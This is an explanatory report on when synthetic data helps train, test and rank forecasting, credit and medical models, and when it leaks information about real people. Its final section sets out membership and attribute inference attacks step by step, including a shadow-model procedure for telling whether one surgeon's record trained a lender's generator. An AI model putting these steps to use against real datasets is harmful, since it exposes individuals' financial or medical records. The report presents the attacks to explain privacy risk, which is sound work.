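In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) ran 4,218 training runs of five forecasting models on seven public datasets, with and without added rule-based synthetic series. Four of the datasets come from electricity transformers, and the others cover weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each model read 96 time steps and predicted the next 96 or 336. The researchers scored the predictions on later real data.

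They generated four types of synthetic series: seasonal patterns with a trend, abrupt switches between regimes, series in which the influence of past values fades slowly, and clusters of volatility with sudden spikes. In the main trials they kept all the real training data and added a mixture of the four types, ranging from a quarter as much as the real data to an equal amount. Error rose in 67 percent of these trials. The table shows the average change in mean squared error when the amounts of real and synthetic data were equal. A channel is one of several series recorded together, such as temperature or humidity.

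| Model | Design | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | Convolutional, mixes channels | −2.3% |
| iTransformer | Transformer, mixes channels | −1.6% |
| SegRNN | Recurrent | +6.2% |
| PatchTST | Transformer, one channel at a time | +8.1% |
| DLinear | Linear, one channel at a time | +19.2% |

TimesNet improved in 26 of the 39 combinations of dataset, horizon and amount tested, and iTransformer in 27 of 38. DLinear improved in only 7 percent of combinations.

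Cazaux and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' architectures. iTransformer learns how channels relate to one another, so it can use the variety in synthetic examples with many channels. TimesNet converts each series into a map of its frequencies over time and benefits from training on a wider range of frequencies. PatchTST and DLinear process each channel separately, so they gain no such benefit from training on series that do not resemble the real ones.

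The explanation fits the ranking, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the five models differ in many other ways. In the main trials, the generator also drew every synthetic channel independently, so iTransformer had no relationships among channels to learn. DLinear may have a simpler problem, which is that a linear model applies the same weights to every input. If the real series repeat every 24 hours and the synthetic ones every 48, a nonlinear network can learn to distinguish them and forecast each correctly, but a linear model's weights have to be a compromise between the two. This can't fully explain the results, since PatchTST is nonlinear and still got worse.

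Synthetic data should help most when real data are scarce. To test this, the researchers kept only 10 or 25 percent of the real training data but based the amount of synthetic data on the dataset's original size. At 10 percent, this gave 5 to 20 synthetic examples for each real one. On the weather data, TimesNet had an error of 0.2841 when trained on 10 percent of the real data plus synthetic series, and 0.2814 with 25 percent plus synthetic series. Its error was 0.2850 with all the real data and no synthetic series.

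The first of these wins is too small to rely on, because its margin of 0.0009 is less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0013 between runs that differed only in their random seed. The second margin, 0.0036, is more convincing, though both results use the best of three amounts of synthetic data. iTransformer recovered 43 percent of the accuracy it had lost when its weather data was cut to a tenth.

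Such gains were also rare. Synthetic series improved on the same reduced real data in 4 of 16 combinations for TimesNet, 3 of 16 for iTransformer and at most one for each of the other models. In the paper's abstract, the figure of 4 in 16 refers to beating the model trained on all the real data, but in the results section it refers to this easier comparison with reduced data.

On average across the five models, none of the four recipes reduced error on its own. The seasonal recipe raised it by 10.5 percent and regime switching by 17.0 percent. Cazaux and colleagues recommend the seasonal recipe, but the mixture of all four raised error less, by 7.7 percent, on the same datasets. The order of the training data mattered more. Models trained on synthetic series first and switched abruptly to real ones halfway through had 24 percent more error than models trained on a constant mixture. A gradual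 switch made almost no difference.

The researchers suggest that financial data, with their regime changes and volatility clusters, could reverse the ranking of the recipes. None of their seven datasets is financial, so the fund would have to test this itself.

### Replacing real series with generated ones

*MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing real training data entirely with synthetic data. The researchers used 30 methods to produce synthetic versions of nine public hourly series, including electricity demand, air pollution, bicycle hire and the price of Bitcoin. Most of the methods learned from about 5,000 hours of real data and generated a series of the same length. Three were pretrained forecasting models that continued the real series. The researchers trained small models, mostly linear models and decision trees, on each synthetic series for 14 prediction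 tasks and tested them on two later stretches of real data.

They report a transfer ratio, which is 1 when synthetic data trains a model as well as real data does. For tasks scored by error, it is the error after training on real data divided by the error after training on synthetic data. For tasks scored by AUC, it compares how far each model exceeds 0.5, the score for guessing:

(AUC from synthetic data − 0.5) / (AUC from real data − 0.5)

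The researchers calculated four median ratios for each method, one for classification and one for regression in each test period. All 120 were significantly below 1, and the highest was 0.98. The table shows the median of those four ratios for selected methods. The last two columns convert this median into scores for a task where training on real data gives an AUC of 0.80 or an error of 1.00.

| Source of the synthetic series | Transfer ratio | AUC | Error |
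|---|---|---|---|
| Best method (proprietary) | 0.95 | 0.785 | 1.05 |
| Diffusion-TS, an open diffusion model | 0.74 | 0.722 | 1.35 |
| Best method using an open VAE | 0.67 | 0.701 | 1.49 |
| Timestral, a pretrained forecaster | 0.39 | 0.617 | 2.56 |

All the authors work for zypl.ai, which developed the proprietary methods, and those methods took the first 11 places in the overall ranking. They fixed their analysis plan before the main run and disclosed the conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot rerun the proprietary methods, and the authors left those methods out of their own replication. The ratio of 0.95 is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that every method fell short, because that finding does not favor the company.

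Timestral's low ratio doesn't mean it forecasts badly, because the researchers used its median forecast, a smooth path without the random ups and downs of real data. In 31 percent of its training trials, that path gave a classification model only one class to learn from, usually because it never crossed the threshold that defined an event. A lender or fund that wants training data from a forecasting model should sample many possible futures from it instead of using the median forecast.

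Many of the methods built a long series by joining generated weeks. Smoothing these joins also made the open VAE's output worse for training in 83 to 93 percent of comparisons, though the planned statistical test of this effect was inconclusive.

Fidelity measures did not reliably predict which synthetic series would train a good model. In the main run, 388 of 956 pairings of a fidelity measure with a utility criterion showed a significant positive correlation, but none did in the replication, which compared fewer methods. The best predictors measured the same events that the models had to forecast, so a lender would learn more from checking the synthetic default rate than from a general similarity score.

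On some tasks, mostly those involving Bitcoin and air pollution, the transfer ratio was meaningless because even the model trained on real data barely beat guessing. If the fund finds that a model trained on synthetic returns forecasts as well as one trained on real returns, it should check that the real-data model works before relying on the comparison.

### Why pretrained forecasters can learn from invented series

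Some of the most accurate general forecasting models were trained largely on synthetic series generated by rules. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the trend. Google trained TimesFM on a mix of real and synthetic series, of which 20 percent was synthetic. Amazon used only synthetic data to train Chronos-2 to combine related series, and a version trained without any real data performed only slightly worse than the full model.

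Timestral, which Mistral AI released in October 2026, was trained first on synthetic series alone and then, for far fewer steps, on a mixture of real and synthetic series. It ranked first on three public benchmarks. TAFSUT, the model by Si Salem and colleagues, was trained similarly. Before training on real data, its error was 1.5 to 2.7 percent lower than that of the synthetic-only Chronos-2 on two benchmarks. After training on real data, it ranked fourth of 28 open-weight models on one benchmark and eighth of 24 on the other.

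These successes do not contradict the losses in the other experiments, because the comparisons differ. The experiments by Cazaux and colleagues and by Varshavskiy and colleagues compared synthetic data with real training data from the dataset they wanted to forecast. The benchmarks test general models on datasets they have not trained on, mostly against other general models, so a high rank does not measure how much worse forecasts are without training on a dataset's own records.

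Scale matters too. Cazaux and colleagues point out that Chronos-2 was trained on millions of series before being applied to any particular dataset, and that it processes several channels together. Processing channels together is probably the least important of these differences. TAFSUT's main network handles one series at a time and takes its basic design from PatchTST, which got worse with synthetic data in Cazaux and colleagues' trials. But with 103 million parameters and a wide variety of synthetic series to train on, the network learned to forecast real ones.

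Petralia and colleagues describe this kind of training as learning a prior over the processes that could have produced a series. An ideal forecaster then weighs each process by how well it fits the history:

p(future | past) = Σ p(future | past, process) · p(process | past)

Suppose half the synthetic series repeat daily and half wander at random. If a new series' history is 999 times as likely under daily repetition as under random wandering, the forecaster gives daily repetition a weight of 99.9 percent, so the irrelevant half of its training does almost no harm. A small model that trains briefly on one dataset has less capacity and less time to learn to weight the processes this way. If no training series repeats daily, daily repetition starts with a weight of zero, and no amount of history can raise it.

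In *SynForecast* (2026), Sprangers, Challu and colleagues trained a small neural network only on synthetic series generated by rules and compared it with the same network trained only on real series from the M4 forecasting competition. The researchers work at Nixtla, which develops the software library they were testing. On hourly data, the error of the network trained on synthetic series was 51 percent higher when each real series had 96 observations, and 4.6 times as high with full histories. Part of the widening came from how the researchers rescaled the data, but the main cause was that the synthetic series lacked daily cycles. On a scale where 1 means entirely seasonal, the typical real series scored 0.92 and the typical synthetic one 0.03. Adding daily and weekly cycles to the synthetic series cut the error by 43 to 62 percent.

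At the other frequencies, the result depended on how much real history was available. With 16 to 36 observations per series, replacing real training data with synthetic data reduced the network's error by 26 to 34 percent on daily, monthly and quarterly data. With full histories, it raised the error by 7 to 17 percent. Real data became better than synthetic data somewhere between 84 and 317 observations, depending on the frequency. The fund's 2,500 days are far above that range, although M4 series may be a poor guide to portfolio returns.

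Training the synthetic version for 300 more steps on the shortest real daily, monthly and quarterly histories raised its error by 26 to 45 percent, probably because the network overfitted the few observations. The same extra training on full histories reduced error by 9 to 13 percent at every frequency except hourly.

A classical method beat every trained model in nine of the ten settings the researchers compared. On quarterly series with 16 observations, an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model had a scaled error of 1.24, while the best version of the network had 1.71. The network had fewer than 200,000 parameters, compared with about 120 million for Chronos-2, so the result is weak evidence about large models. A team with a small model should still compare it with exponential smoothing before spending time on synthetic data.

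### Trading on real markets

*CTBench* (Ang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic returns can replace real ones in training a trading model. It used hourly prices of 452 cryptocurrencies from 2020 to 2024. Eight generators each learned from 500 days of real returns. A forecasting model trained on the synthetic returns then predicted every coin's next hourly return over the following 30 days of real data, and three strategies traded on the predictions. The researchers then repeatedly moved the window forward 30 days and retrained every model, so the models used for each test month had learned only from earlier data.

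In 2021, the forecasting model had the lowest errors when trained on data from the diffusion model Diffusion-TS, but trading strategies based on its forecasts lost money. Training on TimeVAE data gave slightly less accurate forecasts but solid profits, and it stayed profitable in the volatile market of 2022. COSCI-GAN did well in both years but faltered in 2023, and in 2024 most of the generators failed to produce consistent returns. No generator was best throughout. The same forecasting model performed strongly when trained on real data.

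Accuracy and profit can diverge because hourly returns are nearly unpredictable. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and their predictable part has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percent. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 1.0000, in squared percentage points. A model that identifies the predictable part perfectly but makes it three times too large has a higher error, 1.0075. But it ranks the coins correctly by expected return, which a strategy needs and the first model can't provide. Ang and colleagues suggest that Diffusion-TS smoothed away variation that the strategies could have used.

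These profits leave out trading fees. In a separate task, the researchers charged 0.03 percent per trade. At that rate, a strategy that traded a tenth of its portfolio every hour would lose about a quarter of the portfolio's value to fees each year. The dataset also excludes coins with missing prices, so it may omit coins that the exchange delisted, which would create the survivorship bias described earlier.

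A portfolio experiment in *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* is closer to the fund's situation. The researchers chose portfolios using five years of returns at a time, then measured their performance on real returns over the next six months. In two versions, they replaced the five years of real returns with synthetic returns from a trained model.

| Returns used to choose the portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
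|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.89 | 23.4% |
| TimeGAN | 0.84 | 25.1% |
| VAE | 0.78 | 27.6% |

The loss looks small, and the order is plausible, since the VAE had smoothed away extreme moves. But the paper describes a dataset containing only the S&P 500 index, then lists portfolio weights for five stocks and an index fund without explaining where the stocks' returns came from. It also does not report whether the researchers retrained the generators before each test. A generator trained on all the data from 2000 to 2024 would have learned from the 2008 crash before the researchers tested its portfolio on that year.

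Even without these problems, similar Sharpe ratios would be weak evidence. The portfolio weights from real and TimeGAN data differ by at most 2 percentage points, so the two portfolios were bound to perform alike. The comparison also lacks a portfolio chosen without data, such as one with equal amounts of each asset. If that portfolio also had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84, the synthetic returns would have contributed nothing.

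### Borrowers and patients

Loan applications and patient records are tables with one row per person, so results from time series do not carry over directly. Zuo and colleagues tested default prediction on Taiwanese credit card clients. Their model scored 0.158 above guessing when trained on real records and 0.142 when trained on synthetic records from TabDiff. The synthetic records therefore kept 90 percent of the model's skill, measured on a scale similar to that of the transfer ratio. The figure is 85 percent for TVAE, 69 percent for CTGAN and 29 percent for the Gaussian copula. In each case, the model was trained only on synthetic records. The dataset has no later period to test on, so these figures do not show whether the loss would grow as lending conditions change.

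Medical researchers have been making this comparison for years. Varshavskiy and colleagues trace TSTR to a 2017 paper on generating medical time series. But neither their own nine datasets nor the seven that Cazaux and colleagues used include patient data, so a hospital cannot assume that either study's figures apply to its patients.

A hospital also has reason to measure the loss for each group of patients, because a generator can produce too few survivors in one group, as CTGAN did in the MedEqualizer experiment. Suppose 10 of every 100 real patients in a group die, and a generator reproduces all the deaths but only half the survivors. The synthetic death rate is then 10 in 55, or 18 percent, and a model trained on the data would probably predict nearly twice the true risk for that group. The model could still rank patients within the group correctly and achieve a good AUC, so the hospital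 should also compare predicted risks with real death rates.

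## Can synthetic data be used to test a forecasting model?

A generator can be good enough to produce training data but not test data, because errors in test data are harder to catch. If the lender trains a default model on bad synthetic applications, a test on real ones will reveal most of the damage. The lender has no such check when the test applications are themselves synthetic, so it may learn that the score is wrong only after the model has started making decisions.

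### When the generator and the model share a mistake

Suppose the fund's risk model assumes normally distributed returns with 1 percent daily volatility. Under that assumption, losses should exceed 3.09 percent on one day in 1,000, so the fund sets its loss limit there. It tests the limit on a million days from a generator with a nearly normal tail, and losses exceed it on about 1,000 of them, as the model predicted. If real returns have the same volatility but follow a Student-t distribution that obeys the cubic law, losses will exceed the limit on about 6 days in 1,000. The test misses this error because the generator and the risk model both understate how often large losses occur, and generating more days doesn't help.

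The generator and the default model can also share a mistake because they were trained on the same records. If unusually few self-employed applicants defaulted in the 8,000 applications used to train both, the generator will produce too few self-employed borrowers who default, and the model will predict too few defaults among them. The lender can avoid this by training the generator on applications that weren't used to train the model, but that won't remove mistakes that come from a shared assumption.

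An assumption in the generator can even hide the disparity an auditor wants to measure. Many lenders do not record applicants' race, so they cannot directly check whether a model disadvantages a racial group. Ramineni and colleagues propose combining two sources, such as a lender's file that includes savings and occupation, and a census table of occupation by race. In one version, the generator draws an applicant from the lender's file and then assigns a race at the rate the census gives for that occupation. This method assumes that race and savings are unrelated among people in the same occupation.

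Suppose an occupation has equal numbers from groups A and B, and 70 percent of A but only 30 percent of B have high savings. A model that approves everyone with high savings approves A at a rate 40 points higher than B's. In the synthetic file, it approves 50 percent of each group, so the gap does not appear. The two sources alone are not enough to determine the real gap, because they are consistent with any gap from 100 points in A's favor to 100 points in B's.

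In tests on three public datasets, fairness measures from such files were mostly close to the real ones. The best version for the Adult data matched the real ratio of favorable predictions for women and men to within 0.002. The differences were larger for age in a German credit dataset, though the real test file there had only about 57 people aged 25 or under. But conditions were favorable, because Ramineni and colleagues created both sources by splitting one dataset, so both described the same population. One of the columns linking the two halves of the Adult data was also relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife" and nearly reveal a person's sex, while occupation is a much weaker guide to race.

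### Test data that contain the future

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a test of a past decision uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose the fund's ten years include a crash in year eight, and it wants to test how its method of choosing strategies would have worked at the end of year seven. One option was a hedge that costs 1 percent of the portfolio a year and pays out 15 percent in a crash. Over those seven years the hedge would have cost 7 percent and paid nothing, so the fund would have rejected it.

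Now the fund repeats the exercise with a generator trained on all ten years. The artificial histories contain about one crash per decade, so the hedge earns an average of 1.5 percent a year and costs 1 percent. The method picks the hedge, which then pays off in year eight. The method appears to have foresight in the backtest, but this comes from the generator's training data. Someone could catch this in real data by checking the dates, but artificial days have no dates, and nothing in the file shows which of them were derived from year eight.

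The remedy is to train a new generator for each test date, using only data from before that date, as Ang and colleagues did in their cryptocurrency benchmark. At the end of year seven, the fund's training data would then contain no crash, so the artificial histories would probably be too mild, but they would fairly reflect what the fund could have known. The fund could still add a crash to see how the strategy copes, but the result would be a stress scenario, not a measure of how the method would have performed.

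Pretrained generators make this harder because the fund cannot retrain them. TradeFM was trained on trading data up to December 2024, so its synthetic data cannot fairly test a strategy as of 2023.

Near-copies cause another kind of leak. The FCA's expert group warns that synthetic records can end up in test data, and that overlapping records or similar random seeds can inflate scores through memorization. Suppose the lender generates a synthetic file from all its applications, then splits that file into training and test sets. If a fifth of the test records are near-copies of training records, the model may get all of those right. If it also gets 70 percent of the others right, it will score 76 percent overall. To prevent this, the lender has to set aside its test records before training the generator.

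Market data have the same problem. If the fund uses the block bootstrap to build two ten-year histories from its 2,500 days, then trains a model on one and tests it on the other, about 63 percent of the test days will also be in the training history. The group advises investigating any unexplained improvement in performance.

### Estimating accuracy

Even without leaks, a test on synthetic data can give the wrong error rate. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a disease classifier's accuracy on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of synthetic slices with matching demographics. Accuracy was 99.60 percent on the real slices and 98.69 percent on the synthetic slices, so the error rate was more than three times as high on the synthetic ones.

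AUC barely changed, at 0.9996 and 0.9985, so the synthetic images reproduced the classifier's ability to rank cases more closely than its error rate at a fixed cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.09, a value chosen using the synthetic images, reduced the gap in F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.025 to 0.008. A hospital would still need real images to check whether that cutoff suits real patients.

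The synthetic images made the classifier look worse than it was, and the fund's thin-tailed synthetic days made its risk model look better than it was. A lender that sees only the synthetic score cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. The lender also has little reason to rely on synthetic data to measure overall accuracy. If its default model is correct for 80 percent of applicants, testing it on 2,000 real applications would estimate that accuracy with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

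Synthetic tests are more useful for small groups. If the holdout set includes only 20 self-employed applicants over 60, the standard error for that group is 8.9 points. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) address this problem by training a generator on the real test set, generating many more people from the small group, and scoring the model on those. The generator learns from the whole test set how income, debt and default are related, so it needs the small group's records only to learn how that group differs.

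Using synthetic data here replaces a large random error with a smaller random error plus a bias. If the generator's estimate for the group is off by 5 points on average and varies randomly by 3, its typical error is √(5² + 3²) = 5.8 points, compared with 8.9 for the real data. Real data would be more accurate than this generator once the group had about 47 applicants.

Van Breugel and colleagues found that their method estimated performance on minority groups more accurately than real test data alone, and that combining synthetic with real data almost always helped. Because they train the generator on the test set, it doesn't share the model's training records. They measure uncertainty by the spread of estimates from several generators. But generators with the same design and training data can all be wrong in the same direction, and the spread would not reflect this. Their main experiments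 used CTGAN, the generator that left out many of the surviving White patients in the MedEqualizer experiment.

Someone who needs synthetic data for a group rarely has enough real data to check the synthetic data against. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists how to evaluate subgroup fidelity among the open questions for all the main types of generator. The medical imaging researchers found that agreement between real and synthetic scores depended systematically on the size of the subgroup, so good overall agreement doesn't guarantee good agreement for a particular group.

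*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes a way to check this. The researchers use most of a group's real records to measure the model's true performance and treat the remaining 20 percent as the small test set a hospital would normally have. They then compare the error in the performance estimate from that small set with the error in the estimate from a large synthetic cohort. The lender could run the same check on a large group by pretending it had only 20 applicants, as long as it also hid the other applicants' records from the generator.

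### Ranking competing models

Choosing between models is less demanding, because an error that lowers every model's score equally leaves their order unchanged. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats this as the minimum requirement. A synthetic benchmark need not reproduce real accuracy scores, but models that rank higher on real data should also rank higher on synthetic data. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

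ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Some generators pass this test, but others fail badly. *GraphUniverse* (2025) compared how models that learn from networks of connected items ranked on synthetic data and on six real datasets. Rankings from its own generator correlated strongly with the real ones, while those from an older generator, GraphWorld, correlated poorly and sometimes negatively, so a team relying on GraphWorld could have chosen one of the worst models.

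The researchers left simple baseline models out of that analysis because they inflate the correlation. Suppose the lender compares four serious models and four baselines, and the baselines rank last, in the same order, on both real and synthetic data. Even if the synthetic data reverse the order of the serious models, the correlation across all eight is 0.76. But the lender only needs to choose among the serious models, and the correlation for those four is −1.

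*Synthics* (2026) tested whether artificial datasets modeled on physics problems can help choose a model's settings. The ranking of settings on this data closely matched the ranking on real data. Data from random formulas gave a weaker match, and pure noise gave none. Settings chosen on the artificial data performed about as well on 20 real tasks as settings chosen on other real data, partly because many settings, including the tenth best, were nearly as good as the best. Neither project used loans or market returns.

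For the lender, the main danger is a generator that resembles one of the candidate models. The small Bayesian network described earlier has no link from age to default, so using age won't improve a model's score in a test on that network's output. Data from a Gaussian copula would similarly favor a simple model over one that finds complicated relationships, because the copula may have dropped them. The lender can check for this by seeing whether the candidates' ranking changes across output from two or three very different generators.

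### Rare and invented conditions

Synthetic tests are most useful for finding how a model can fail. If the fund's software crashes when interest rates turn negative, or the lender's model approves an applicant with no income, the fault is real even if the scenario is unlikely. A pass is weaker evidence, because the test covers only scenarios that someone thought of or the generator could produce.

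Van Breugel and colleagues also use generators to test models on a changed population. The tester changes the distribution of some columns and lets the generator fill in the rest as before:

p(new population) = p(other columns | changed columns) · p_new(changed columns)

If the lender expects to expand into a town with older residents, it can draw ages from that town's census and generate the other columns. This assumes that those columns depend on age in the same way as before.

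That assumption is likely to fail in a recession. Suppose 20 percent of applicants have low incomes and default at a rate of 15 percent, while the others default at 5 percent. The overall default rate is 7 percent. If the lender doubles the share of low-income applicants in the synthetic data, the overall rate rises to 9 percent. But a real recession might also raise the two groups' default rates to 25 and 8 percent, making the overall rate 14.8 percent. The lender can impose those higher rates, but the test then depends on the lender's own assumptions about how a recession affects defaults.

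### Retraining a generator on its own output

Before using a generator for backtests, the fund wants to know whether it preserves the profits and losses of trading strategies. Cetingoz and Lehalle tested this with a strategy that bets on reversals. It ranks 433 stocks by their returns over the past h days, buys the worst-performing fifth and shorts the best-performing fifth. They ran it on 100 artificial histories from their GAN-based generator and 100 from the block bootstrap, which joined 63-day stretches of real returns.

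With a nine-day look-back, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 in the training period. Its median Sharpe ratio was 0.67 in the bootstrap histories but only 0.10 in the generated ones. A simpler version that only bought stocks had similar Sharpe ratios in both sets of histories, because its returns depend mostly on the market as a whole, which generators learn well.

The generator seems to have erased most of the strategy's profit, but the training period might just have been lucky. In the generator's own histories, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.3 over 12 years, and it takes 120 years to reduce it to 0.1. Nobody has 120 years of comparable data from a real market. Cetingoz and Lehalle therefore created an artificial market where they could calculate the right answer:

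1. Train a generator on the 12 years of real returns.
2. Treat this generator as the true market. Simulate enough data from it to calculate the strategy's true Sharpe ratio, and set aside one 12-year sample.
3. Train a second generator of the same type on that sample alone.
4. Run the strategy on the second generator's output and compare the results with the true values.

They also applied the block bootstrap to the 12-year sample. The last two columns of the table give medians.

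| Look-back in days | True Sharpe ratio | In the 12-year sample | Block bootstrap | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 17 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| 41 | −0.19 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.52 |
| 61 | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.61 |

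Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that this type of generator can rediscover patterns at short time scales but is probably unsuitable for scales longer than a month. Their figures support the conclusion about long scales better than the one about short scales. The second generator was closer to the truth than the bootstrap at 9, 13 and 17 days, but the bootstrap was closer at 1 and 5 days. Across all 16 look-back periods they report, the bootstrap was closer in 12 and had an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the second generator.

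The bootstrap went wrong where the 12-year sample was lucky, because it reproduces the luck in its sample. The second generator may have succeeded at 9 to 17 days because it removes most of a strategy's profit, which makes it look accurate whenever the true value is near zero. The true value was near zero here because the first generator had already removed the profit. At 13 days, the first generator cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.44 on real data to 0.03, and the second cut it from 0.72 on the artificial sample to 0.07.

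Cetingoz and Lehalle present the test as a necessary condition, meant to detect bad models rather than validate good ones. Suppose a crude generator draws each day's returns independently of the day before, so that betting on reversals earns almost nothing in its data. A second copy trained on that data will also show almost no profit from reversals, so the pair will pass the test even if reversals are profitable in the real market. The test can show that a type of generator fails to learn from its own data, but checking whether it has learned the market requires real data.

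### Planted money laundering

Banks that test software for detecting money laundering can't measure what share of it the software finds in real transactions, because nobody knows how much went unnoticed. Synthetic data can solve this problem. In the dataset built by the FCA, the Alan Turing Institute and two companies, experts planted the laundering, so the organizers can count what each tool misses.

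Gosland and colleagues first ran established detection methods on the data to check that the planted cases were neither all obvious nor all undetectable, and found that they varied in difficulty. The synthetic data's summary statistics were close to those of the source data. But the team could not always tell whether a pattern came from the planted laundering, the privacy protection, or an interaction between them. Some customers had implausibly many accounts, and there were inconsistent branch identifiers and currency oddities. The team documented the flaws it could not fix without harming privacy or realism.

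Flaws like these can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Ordinary customers' payments follow sequences, such as a salary followed by rent, but the generator produced each transaction independently. Laundering often consists of sequences too, so a tool that flags any orderly sequence might do well on the synthetic data but raise far too many false alarms at a real bank. The team tried to limit this problem by building the laundering patterns on accounts the generator had already produced, instead of inserting obvious sequences.

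Gosland and colleagues also warn that firms may tune their tools to the planted patterns without getting better at detecting laundering in general. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of cases that follow the planted patterns but only 10 percent of cases that follow patterns the experts don't know. If real laundering is split evenly between the two, the tool finds only 50 percent of it.

The FCA scheduled a trial of the dataset with software developers for May 13 to July 8, 2026, according to Laura Wiles's *FCA launches synthetic data AML solution tech sprint*. The FCA does not appear to have published the results by early December. The most informative result would compare how the same tools rank on the synthetic data and at a real bank. In November, the FCA announced that it will also use a synthetic dataset of its own in 2027 experiments on whether quantum machine learning can help detect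 financial crime, as EconoTimes reported in *UK Regulator Plans 2027 Quantum Experiments on Financial Crime*.

### Simulated customers

Some companies now test products and advertising on simulated customers, which are usually language models told to answer as a particular kind of person. Global Finance reported in June 2026 that U.S. Bank uses "synthetic audiences" to model groups such as wealthy households and refine its campaigns before launch. U.S. Bank is the only bank the article specifically describes as doing this, although the headline refers to banks in general.

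PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026) also mentions the FCA's AI Live Testing program, in which several large banks take part. The article lists the program's uses as payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and identity checks. None of these requires simulated customers, so the program is poor evidence that testing products on simulated customers is widespread.

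Global Finance gives no figures on how well the synthetic audiences predicted real customers' behavior. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) explains why the predictions might be more accurate for some groups than for others. Language models have less training data about some groups, including older people, people with low incomes and people who spend little time online. If the simulated customers don't reflect the circumstances that stop people from taking up an offer, the simulation will overestimate demand in the groups where those circumstances are most common.

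An overall comparison can hide this. Suppose a simulation predicts that 30 percent of low-income customers and 35 percent of everyone else will take a new credit card, and the real figures are 12 and 34 percent. If a fifth of customers have low incomes, the overall prediction is 34 percent and the real figure is just under 30. That gap may look tolerable, but the prediction for low-income customers is two and a half times the real figure. The same paper recommends choosing which groups to check before looking at any synthetic data, based on the decision being made. For an energy tariff, the groups might include income bands and types of housing.

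Simulated customers also raise the problems of shared mistakes and look-ahead leakage. If the same language model writes an advertisement and plays the customers who judge it, it may favor its own style. If a bank checks its simulated customers against an old survey, the results may already have been in the model's training data. New answers from real people avoid both problems. The paper argues that when such answers are scarce, they are better used to correct the synthetic estimates, much as prediction-powered inference does, than to retrain the model.

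## Can synthetic data reveal information about real people?

A generator of synthetic loan applicants is trained on the records of real ones. If it retains too much about some of them, its output can reveal information about them, even though no synthetic applicant is meant to represent a particular person. This risk mainly concerns the lender and other organizations that hold records on customers or patients, since the fund's returns describe a portfolio rather than a person.

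A large neural network can store some of its training records and reproduce them almost exactly in synthetic data, which researchers call memorization. A generator can also leak information by producing too many records close to a real one. Suppose a real applicant is a 58-year-old veterinarian with $212,000 of debt, and the synthetic file contains nine veterinarians in their late fifties who owe between $205,000 and $220,000. None of the nine is a copy, but together they suggest that someone like the real applicant was in the training records. *Risk In Context* (2025) considers it a failure when a generator either reproduces its training records or crowds its output around particular parts of them.

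Memorized records are also easier to predict. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) bases an attack on this. It trains models on the synthetic data to predict each column from the others, then hides one value at a time in a real person's record and checks how closely the models predict it. If their predictions of debt are usually off by $40,000 but come within $3,000 for the veterinarian, the generator was probably trained on the veterinarian's record.

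### What an attacker can learn

Leaks differ in what the attacker finds out, and so in the harm they can do.

| Type of disclosure | What the attacker learns | Example for a bank customer | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A known person's record was among the training records | She is in a file of people who defaulted | He attended an HIV clinic |
| Attribute inference | A missing detail about a known person | How much she owes | His diagnosis |
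| Linkage | A record, or several records, belong to a particular person | Her name, attached to a spending history | His name, attached to a medical history |
| Singling out | A description fits exactly one person in the real records | The only borrower over 80 with a business loan | The only patient in a district with a rare disease |

The harm from membership inference depends on what the training records have in common. If they cover only people who defaulted on a loan, anyone who establishes that a person's record is included learns that the person defaulted, and a landlord or employer could use that against them. Membership reveals little if the records cover all customers of a bank that nearly every adult in town uses. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, classify membership inference as a form of linkage because it ties a person to a dataset.

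A person can be singled out in data without being named, but a neighbor who reads that one borrower over 80 has a business loan may be able to name that borrower. This possibility also affects whether the law treats the data as anonymous.

Attribute inference is easy to confuse with learning a general pattern. Suppose the synthetic data show that 70 percent of self-employed applicants over 60 have large debts. An attacker who guesses that any such person has large debts will be right 70 percent of the time, even about people who never applied for a loan. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure the leak as the attacker's success rate when the person's record was in the training data minus the rate when it was not. If those rates are 78 and 70 percent, the leak is 8 percentage points. The general pattern can still harm an applicant, but removing that person's record from the training data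 would not prevent the harm.

### How a membership test works

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain surgeon, who earns $900,000 a year, applied to the lender. The attacker knows the details that would be on her application, has a collection of similar applications from elsewhere, and knows which software the lender used. The method that Stadler and colleagues describe would then go as follows:

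1. Draw many random sets of applications from the collection. Train a generator on each set and produce synthetic files from it.
2. Add the surgeon's application to each set, train a new generator and produce more files.
3. Reduce every file to a few numbers, such as the highest income, the share of applicants in each occupation and the correlations between columns. Train a classifier on these numbers to tell the files made with the surgeon from the files made without her.
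4. Apply the classifier to the file that the lender released.
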